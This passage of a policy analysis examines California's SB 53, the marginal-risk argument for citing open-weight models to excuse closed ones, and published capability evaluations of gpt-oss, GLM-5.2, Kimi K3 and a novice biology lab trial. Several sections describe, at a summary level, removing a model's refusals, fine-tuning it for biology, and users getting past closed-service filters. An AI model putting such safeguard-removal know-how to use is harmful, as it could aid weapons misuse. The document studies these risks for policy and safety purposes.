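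The company would have to put such a clause in the framework it designates under SB 53. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to comply with the governance framework, under which it doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI could reply that the two documents together describe its practices, as the governance framework states. But the governance framework also describes the Preparedness Framework as the place for practices that go beyond legal requirements, so it would be odd to read the Preparedness Framework as permitting weaker safeguards.

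### Changing the baseline after publication

If a large developer makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Replacing "tools available in 2021" with "tools available at the time of assessment" would surely be material, because it could move a model from Tier 2 to Tier 1. The developer wouldn't need anyone's approval for the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

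A company may also disagree that a change is material. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) lists the revision under the heading "Threshold Clarification". SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the revision because it was to the voluntary policy. If a company made a similar change to its statutory framework, labeling it a clarification would not settle whether it was material. A court would probably look at whether the new wording could change the result for some model.

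The duty to justify changes works best for fixed baselines. A company that has committed itself to the tools of 2021 must edit its framework before it can count a newer open-weight model. If the framework refers to "existing tools" instead, the company may be able to count a stronger open-weight model when one comes out without editing anything. It can then argue that it has not modified its framework, even though the same wording now produces a different result. The act also does not require a company to justify the baseline in its first published framework.

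This weakens one of the benefits Anthropic saw in SB 53. When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic said the law ensures that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensifies. The law makes it hard to delete a commitment quietly, but it does much less about a commitment whose wording allows the requirements to weaken as competitors release new models.

### Misleading statements and good faith

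SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements also limits how a company can describe its results. Suppose a company writes "our model poses no catastrophic risk" because an open-weight model gives the same dangerous help. A reader would reasonably conclude that the company's model can't give such help. It would be much safer to say that the model gives expert-level help with some hazardous tasks but adds little to what people can get from a named open-weight model. That wording discloses both the danger and the baseline, so it is misleading only if one of those facts is wrong.

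The ban isn't limited to the statutory framework, so statements in a voluntary policy can also violate it. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and says in a footnote that it hasn't adopted any statutory definition. A risk that threatens 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53 yet fall far short of Anthropic's meaning. The policy itself is hard to call misleading because of the footnote, but a press release that repeats the conclusion about catastrophic risk without the footnote would be easier to challenge.

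OpenAI's governance framework has a smaller problem of this kind. It describes severe harm as including more than 50 "fatalities", whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. This is probably loose drafting, because the framework also says it covers catastrophic risks as the act defines them. But a reviewer who relied only on the fatality count could wrongly leave out an attack that injured hundreds of people and killed few.

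The exception to the ban requires both good faith and reasonableness. A company that relied on the but-for reading could say that no court has rejected it, and notes made when it decided would help show that it took the question seriously. Claiming that an open-weight model's answers are public information under the exclusion would be less reasonable, since the text of the act rules that out.

The exception covers only statements. If a company promises to measure against the tools of 2021 but its testers use a current open-weight model, it has failed to comply with its framework, and an honest mistake is no defense under this provision. The Attorney General might struggle to prove the failure when the framework leaves the final decision to a holistic judgment. Proof would be easier if the company had named its baseline and published the test results.

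SB 53 can penalize a company for misdescribing its baseline or departing from it, but probably not for openly choosing a weak one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to this kind of limit, arguing that "mere transparency is insufficient".

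## The argument that help already available adds no risk

A company that measures its closed model against a downloadable one needs a better reason than the fact that SB 53 probably won't penalize it for doing so. The usual reason is an argument about marginal risk:

1. Rules on dangerous help should target the risk that a model adds.
2. What a person can already get is part of the starting point for measuring added risk.
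3. Released open-weight models are among the things a person can get.
4. Those models give help equivalent to the closed model's.
5. So the closed model's help adds nothing that restricting it would prevent.

"Restricting" can mean refusing certain requests, limiting who may open an account, or delaying a launch. The conclusion follows from the four premises if "can get" and "equivalent" keep the same meanings throughout the argument, but their meanings often change.

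### Where the argument comes from

The premises come from a debate over whether developers should publish model weights at all. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

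1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defenses.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their own trial runs, they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, but a lot in fake sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts make such images and users could easily get around any guardrails. The method has held up better than these verdicts, which date from early 2024, since the models have changed a great deal.

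The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used the same idea in a report to the president that July. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. The agency thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

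NTIA's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for calling a risk marginal. The risk must be greater from open models than from comparable closed ones. It must be greater than the risk from search engines, other non-AI technology and smaller AI models. It must also be greater than the risk from weights that developers have already released. This last condition includes released models in the baseline, as the third premise does.

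The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right measure for assessing greater openness. In November, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) restated the argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They wrote that an open model adds minimal net risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. They also warned that a comparison made on release day doesn't establish how much harm the model could do after other people modify it.

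### Turning the argument round

These works are mainly about whether publishing a model's weights adds risk. Several companies have left room to use the argument differently, by citing an open-weight model to excuse their own closed one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen published safety frameworks as of October 2025 and found that at least six refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. Microsoft's is unusually direct. Under it, the company considers the uplift a model gives over other available tools, including "currently available open-weights models".

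The case against restricting open models can't simply be reused for closed ones, because the restrictions have different drawbacks. A limit on publishing weights takes something valuable from researchers and small companies, who can study and adapt an open-weight model in ways that a closed service doesn't allow. NTIA wanted to avoid treating open models more strictly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. A filter for weapons questions on a closed service has drawbacks too, but it doesn't take away anybody's copy of the weights.

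Releasing a model's weights also changes what a rule can still achieve. NTIA included already released weights in its baseline because limits on publication work best before release, whereas limits on a closed model can still work afterwards. NTIA noted that already released weights matter most for policies that restrict the availability of weights, which SB 53 does not do.

The two versions of the argument can also reinforce each other. For example, one lab might offer a model behind filters that determined users sometimes get past. A second lab then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, reasoning that the release adds little risk because the first lab's filters can be bypassed. The first lab then drops its filters because the second lab's weights are already available. The public now has an unfiltered service and free weights where it once had only a filtered service, yet both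 labs can say they added almost no risk. NTIA cautioned against part of this reasoning, writing that marginal analysis doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model just because equally unsafe systems exist. It wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models.

### Should rules target only added risk?

A good reason for the first premise is that rules aimed at added risk put effort where it can prevent harm. But rules can do more than prevent a particular person from getting help. A government can use a disclosure law such as SB 53 to learn about a danger that no single company can remove.

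If a state agency learned that a closed model gives expert help with a biological weapon and that a downloadable model gives the same help, the second fact would make the news worse. The agency could no longer count on a company to switch the capability off, so it might want to act elsewhere, for example by making companies that sell synthetic DNA check what their customers order. Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, which is to assess how easily society could defend itself, depends on somebody having this information. An assessment that omits the danger because another model also poses it would leave the agency uninformed when other defenses matter most.

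NTIA favored examining closed models for a related reason: it considered them good indicators of what open-weight models would later be able to do. It recommended that the government encourage audits of certain closed models and require them where it had the authority. It called the time between a capability appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones the "policymaking runway". This reason is strongest while the closed model is ahead. Once an open-weight model gives the same help, policymakers have no such time left for that capability, although testing the closed model may still show which capabilities open-weight models will gain next.

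NTIA acknowledged that monitoring can burden companies, especially smaller ones, and that compelled disclosures can be intrusive or expose proprietary information. These drawbacks justify keeping reports short and protecting trade secrets, but they are much smaller than the harm of withholding a useful model from the public.

Someone can accept the whole marginal-risk argument and still want closed models assessed, as some opponents of restrictions do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Yet it also supports requiring frontier developers, if necessary, to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document why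 they decided to release.

Another objection is moral. The essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that people don't usually think "on the margin" about harming others. That is a good point about blame, but a legislature choosing between rules also has to consider what each would prevent. If a murderer is certain to get poison from one shop, a rule that binds only the shop next door won't prevent the murder.

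Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths. The comparison fits some AI risks well. If a chatbot gives bad health advice, each additional user may be harmed, whatever other chatbots do. It fits help with weapons less well, because an attacker who already has a complete answer may gain nothing from a second copy. Williams and colleagues also mention a closer case from biology. If several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the added risk from one more fairly low. But those laboratories work under strict oversight, and AI companies don't.

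### What it means that a person "can get" something

An open-weight model can be available to people who are unable to use it. Kapoor and colleagues observe that barriers such as expertise and the cost of computing may remain even when anyone can download the weights. They also distinguish three ways of running a model, which present very different obstacles: on one's own machines, on a general cloud service, or through a company that specializes in hosting models.

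| | Closed service | Open-weight model through a hosting company | Open-weight model on a person's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Any phone or computer | Any phone or computer | From a laptop to very expensive servers, depending on the model |
| Skill | Very little | Little | Enough to install and run the model, and more to modify it |
| Refusing requests | The operator can refuse and can add filters later | The host can refuse if it chooses to | The model may refuse, but people can remove most of its safeguards |
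| Keeping a record | The operator can log use | The host can log use, but the developer doesn't see it by default | Nobody else needs to know |
| Cutting off a user | The operator can close the account | The host can close the account | Nobody can |

Here is an invented example of why this matters. Of 100 people who want dangerous help, 30 could get a certain open-weight model running and coax the answer out of it. The other 70 lack the equipment, the skill or the patience. A closed service with no safeguards would give all 100 the same answer in the same words. Its safeguards, if it had them, would stop nine in ten of those 70 people:

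people whom the closed service newly helps, without safeguards = 100 − 30 = 70

people whom it newly helps, with safeguards = 10% × 70 = 7

The safeguards keep 63 people from getting help, even though the two models' answers are identical. A test that compares only the answers would put the closed model's added help at zero.

Defenders of the argument can reply, with some justification, that these obstacles are shrinking. Hosting companies provide the equipment and handle most of the setup for their customers. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They warn that an ordinary user doesn't have to do the difficult work, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone. But they think misuse of the very largest open-weight models is mostly a concern with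 well-resourced actors, since running and modifying those models takes substantial computing power and expertise. So the figure of 30 in the example could be 5 for a huge model and 95 for a small one. At 95, the closed service's safeguards would protect against five people at most, and the marginal-risk argument would be nearly right.

### Refusing, logging and banning

A closed service can keep a record of who asked, so the risk of being noticed is an obstacle separate from the need for equipment and skill. Even the AI Frontiers commentary concedes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's access restrictions and filters measurably lower risk in several categories.

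But safeguards on closed services do fail. People find wordings that get past them, and some companies let customers train a hosted model further, which can weaken its refusals. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is inherently safer. They point out that an operator may not be able to tell whether a request to find flaws in software comes from a criminal or from the software's owner. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter says that the protections available to closed models "might end up providing significant additional protection", but that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was still limited in 2024.

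A careful attacker may also avoid the monitored service. Its filters would then catch mainly careless and impulsive people, who may be less likely to carry out a complicated attack. This weakens the case for refusals as a defense against the most capable attackers, but refusals still help somewhat, because an attacker who has to switch to a downloaded model loses time and may do worse with it.

Monitoring is also useful when refusing a question would prevent nothing because the person would download a model and ask that instead. The operator can still learn that somebody asked. Tse and colleagues suggest using records of abuse on closed services to infer how people misuse comparable open-weight models, whose developers can't watch their users. If an operator stopped monitoring because an open model was available, misuse of the open model would therefore also become harder to detect.

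### Whether released models belong in the starting point

California's exclusion contradicts the third premise. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses "pre-AI" for a baseline without modern AI systems and "post-AI" for one that includes the already available models that enable the most risk.

The simplest defense of the third premise is that the open-weight models exist. To estimate how many attacks a restriction would prevent, a regulator has to predict what people would do after being refused, and some of them would use a downloaded model. An estimate that ignored this would exaggerate the benefit of the restriction. A pre-AI baseline instead measures how much AI helps altogether, which is useful for deciding how worried to be.

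Availability can also depend on choices that people could still change. NTIA points out that large and heavily used models are more likely to run on commercial data centers, which makes legal measures such as takedown requests somewhat more effective against them. If a few hosting companies provide nearly all the practical access to a very large model, a government could also ask them to refuse dangerous requests. A small model that runs on a laptop, by contrast, is almost permanently available. The premise also does not address the worry about letting every release raise the baseline for the next.

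### Equivalent on a test and equivalent in use

The fourth premise is a factual claim, and whether it is true depends on which models and which kinds of help are compared. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones. Some tests of the claim would be misleading even if their scores were accurate.

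One way is to compare totals. Let an open-weight model and a closed model each answer 70 out of 100 dangerous questions correctly. (These numbers are invented too.) They look equivalent. But if only 50 of the questions are ones that both get right, then

questions answered by at least one model = 70 + 70 − 50 = 90

and a person who already has the open model gains 20 answers from the closed one. Williams and colleagues raise the same concern when they note that people could combine two models with slightly different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone. To show that the closed model adds nothing, its developer would have to show that the open one covers the same questions, and that it can also help when a user's attempt goes wrong.

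Safeguards further complicate the comparison. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced person could get out of it after modifying it, whereas a developer can judge a closed model as customers will use it, with its filters on. Both methods are sensible for assessing a single model, but comparing their results is risky. If a closed model matches the modified open one only with its filters off, it gives the public much less help with them on. Equal scores with the filters off then reflect help that the filters normally block, so they give the developer little reason to remove the filters.

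Open weights make an honest comparison easier. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards, since companies keep some of that information secret and public descriptions may be exaggerated. But a developer can run an open-weight model on its own machines and give it the same tasks as the developer's own model. The developer still can't be sure it has found everything a determined person could get out of the open-weight model.

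### Where the argument is right

A restriction that prevents no harm is a bad one, even if the burden is small, and the people it burdens are mostly honest. A vaccine researcher asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so a filter that blocks the attacker may also block the researcher. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed models without safety filters to simulate how people really talk, including offensive speech, and who would have found most closed models unusable for this. If nearly every attacker can run an equally helpful open-weight model, a strict filter on the closed one delays a handful of careless people while obstructing thousands of scientists.

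Giving vetted scientists a less restricted version reduces this problem, and developers of open models have begun to use similar arrangements. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through an online service, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. But vetting takes time, and a student or a small laboratory may never get through it.

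Absolute thresholds, which depend only on what a model can do, can also penalize the more careful developer. A company that tests thoroughly will discover dangerous capabilities, report them and pay for safeguards, while a competitor that publishes equally capable weights after little testing has nothing to report. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar imbalance in the White House's voluntary review, which covers certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly not open ones. The article adds that Z.AI had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, which preceded the model it released in stages.

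The careful company may lose customers as well. Some users whom its filters wrongly refuse will switch to the downloaded model, where nobody keeps a log, so a strict rule could leave more people using AI without supervision. Williams and colleagues reply that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and staff, and protect a company after an accident. That may be true for a hospital choosing a supplier, but probably less so for a programmer who just wants an answer.

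This unfairness is a good reason to require developers of capable open-weight models to test them too, and sometimes to let a closed service use lighter filters. It is not a reason for the careful company to stop testing its own model or to withhold the results.

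## What open-weight models have been measured to do

The marginal-risk argument works only if open-weight models give the same help as closed ones. They come close on some written tests but are well behind on long tasks that a model has to carry out by itself. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of how well open-weight and closed models guide a person through failed attempts in a laboratory, which is the help that worries people most.

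### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how they made a version that no longer refused requests, trained it further to be as good at biology as possible, and let it search the web. They assumed the attacker would have technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

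The team compared this version with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that they also ran without refusals, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped run four more tests on subjects such as molecular biology and virology.

| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
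|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, meaning things experts mostly learn from experience | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Higher by a statistically significant margin |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

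Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a web browser. Without a browser, the version OpenAI released did about as well as another open-weight model on most of the tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of OpenAI's "High" danger level.

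In mid-2025, the open-weight model gpt-oss, after expert retraining, was roughly level in biology with o3, a closed model released in April. That is decent evidence for the claim of equivalence, but o3 was not the strongest closed model available. In July, OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology, and it released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. The study did not test whether gpt-oss matched either of them.

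Some of the study's limits make gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. The team didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so it underestimated what a determined person could get out of them. On the other hand, the training data covered only some of the relevant skills and the tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have gotten more out of gpt-oss. OpenAI was also judging its own product shortly before launch. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their results are noisy and that most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for steps an attacker would find difficult. The team also left out how easy each model is to run and how often it makes things up, which would both matter a lot to a novice.

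On the test of tacit knowledge, gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models scored about a point apart. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 points below OpenAI's closed model, whereas Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained version scored one point above o3. The two figures may be for different versions of gpt-oss. The best open and closed models were within five points of the estimate for human experts. But even the retrained gpt-oss didn't match experts at finding errors in protocols.

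The researchers also trained a version for cybersecurity. It scored below o3 on every test, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

### Evaluations of the 2026 models

The strongest open-weight models have improved a great deal since gpt-oss. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have tested some of them.

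CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The table compares its scores with those of three closed models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
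| Olympiad science problems (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Difficult security puzzles (CTF Archive) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Exploiting flaws in a browser engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 is about level with the closed models on the graduate-level science questions and not far behind on the olympiad problems. It is much weaker on the other three tests, scoring less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Part of the reason may be that every model scores near the maximum on the graduate-level questions, so a better model has little room to pull ahead. Developers can also tune a model to public questions, which could help explain the weaker result on PortBench, a private test, but GLM-5.2 also does badly on the two security tests,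 which are public. The length of the work probably matters more, because building an exploit takes many steps and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result, while a science question takes only one good reply.

CAISI turned off the closed models' outer safeguards when it measured capabilities, so the table doesn't show what an ordinary customer could get from those models.

CAISI's biology test measured whether a model answered sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the US models that CAISI tested, and in more detail. It is unknown whether its answers were more useful, because a detailed but wrong answer would also score well. CAISI had earlier evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, on cybersecurity, software,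 scientific knowledge and mathematics. That evaluation also had no separate score for hazardous biology.

Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, narrowed the gap in cybersecurity but didn't close it. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In the most serious category, where an attacker can run any code on the target, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models succeeded on 20 on average. The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best closed models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while two closed models did so six or seven times in ten.

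Developers have published their own biological evaluations. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight programming model from Meta. Its testers used public and private evaluations, ranging from basic scientific knowledge to specialized work, and concluded that an open release was unlikely to increase the risk of the two chemical and biological outcomes in Meta's framework at the time. That seems plausible for a model built to write code, but a large general-purpose model might increase the risk more.

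The developer of a model called Beam used the same four SecureBio tests as the gpt-oss study. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect on the risk from biological weapons as "Limited". Beam answered each knowledge question in a single reply without tools, so the scores don't measure how well it would help someone whose experiment keeps failing.

### How many months open-weight models are behind

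People often describe the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, meaning the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model can match. The research group Epoch AI estimated the general lag at four months in May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The gap rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the closed one, instead of coming close enough that chance could explain the difference.

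AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cybersecurity alone, using 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes later estimates for cybersecurity and for working out from photos how to assemble IKEA furniture.

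| Source | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter method |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Some estimates are longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the best closed models are less than a year ahead, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research from 2024 and 2025 that found a lag of 6 to 12 months.

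The true general lag may be longer than four months. Epoch AI points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledges that its comparison may be unfair to open-weight models, because people often run them through hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

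A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned newly published Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Open-weight models can also be cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress.

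### Why there is no biological lag

These figures don show that open-weight models will match new closed models' help with biological weapons after about four months. AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its cyber results, and a model can gain several points on Epoch AI's index from mathematics and programming without getting any better at biology.

On SecureBio's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3, although the models' scores on Epoch AI's index would have suggested a clear win for o3. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3, a gap nearly as large as the average one between open and closed models in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the index describes the ordinary gpt-oss, not the retrained version, and the margins of error on the two index scores overlap.

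A general index could also understate how far open-weight models lag in biology. Some developers remove hazardous biology from their training data, which could leave an open-weight model further behind in that field than in others. A closed developer may also train a model specially for scientists and gain a lead in biology that hardly shows up in a general index.

A lag in biology is also hard to measure because it requires a test on which better models keep scoring higher. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AI models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and now exceed it by up to 60%. Once most good models do well on a test, small differences in score are weak evidence of which model is ahead. The date that matters for a weapons threshold is when a model became good enough to help, and no estimate of the lag includes it.

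Even within one field, a lag measured in the past doesn't predict the next gap. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it can't tell from its estimate whether future open-weight models will repeat them. The age of a company's own model therefore matters a great deal if the company wants to cite an open-weight one. Open-weight models have probably matched last year's closed models by now in most fields, but they probably haven't matched new flagship models, at least on long tasks.

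### What novices did in a real laboratory

A model can answer troubleshooting questions well and still be of little use to someone new to lab work. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could use both the internet and then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use.

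The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks. In the group with AI models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 did (6.6%):

uplift = 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points

That is a difference of one person, so it doesn't show that the models hurt performance, either. Other results favored the models. On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

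After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The data best fit a modest benefit, but they are also compatible with a slight reduction in the chance of success or with more than a doubling.

The core tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial was too small to reliably detect whether AI models helped with them. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A company that cites the 5.2% and 6.6% success rates as proof that AI models don't help novices would be claiming more than the trial can support.

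The trial suggests some reasons why good test scores may not turn into results in the lab. Test questions usually come from experts, who know the right terms and can spot a bad answer in a way novices often can't. The models made frequent mistakes when a task required analyzing DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

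### What the trial implies about open-weight models

Hong and colleagues blocked models from other companies, and the models they list were all closed, so the trial can't show whether an open-weight model would have done as well.

The trial still has some bearing on today's open-weight models, which have overtaken the closed models of mid-2025 on general tests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.3 for o3 and 146.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which the participants could use. Someone who downloads a leading open-weight model now probably has help at least comparable in general ability to what the trial offered. If the trial's estimate of a modest benefit is about right, open-weight models may already provide a similar benefit. This is only a guess about biology, for the same reasons that the lag on general tests doesn't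 measure the lag in biology.

Comparing open-weight and closed models directly would take a much larger trial. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20% of novices succeed at a task with an open-weight model and 25% with a closed one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, or roughly 14 times as many participants in total as Hong and colleagues had. A difference of that size could matter a lot for a catastrophic risk, but researchers running a trial of ordinary size would probably miss it and report that the two models were equally helpful.

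The only large laboratory trial is more than a year older than the latest benchmark results. Nobody appears to have published a later laboratory trial that used 2026 models, or one that tested experts instead of novices. Anthropic's trial of weapons planning doesn't replace such a trial because it measured only written plans.

### Removing hazardous material from the training data

Open-weight developers can try to limit their models' knowledge of dangerous subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with material related to biological threats removed. These models had much less knowledge of those subjects than unfiltered models and performed about as well on others. They were also far more resistant to later attempts to add the missing material than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could still use hazardous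 information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the results may not fully apply to the largest models.

OpenAI tried a milder measure with gpt-oss, cutting several biology-related training data sets roughly in half, but the result was less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's closed o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests but was trained without that cut. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology when neither model refused to answer, but it wasn't.

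These findings don't really conflict, because halving a data set leaves plenty of examples of the same facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the facts altogether. OpenAI had separately filtered the gpt-oss data for hazardous content, and the comparison with o4-mini doesn't isolate that filter's effect. Wallace and colleagues think that putting the filtered documents back might make gpt-oss more capable than their retraining did.

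Web access is a bigger problem for filtering. Browsing accounted for much of the gain in the gpt-oss study, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information missing from their training data if a tool retrieved it. Filtering should therefore reduce an open-weight model's help more when the model is offline than when it can search the web. It works best for material that is hard to find on the public web, which SB 53's public-information exclusion is also least likely to cover.

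Filtering also limits only the models of developers who do it. A company comparing its closed model with what people can download would pick the most helpful open-weight model rather than the most carefully filtered one.

### Which kinds of help look matched

Open-weight models appear to match closed models on short written answers about established science. A closed developer concerned only that its model explains textbook biology well could probably find an open-weight model that explains it just as well. The developer could probably also find the same information in a textbook, so it would have little need to rely on the open-weight model under SB 53.

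In mid-2025, a version of gpt-oss that skilled engineers had retrained nearly matched o3 at written troubleshooting. The institutes' reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't show whether open-weight models are still that close to closed ones, because they contain no accuracy scores for hazardous biology. Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models.

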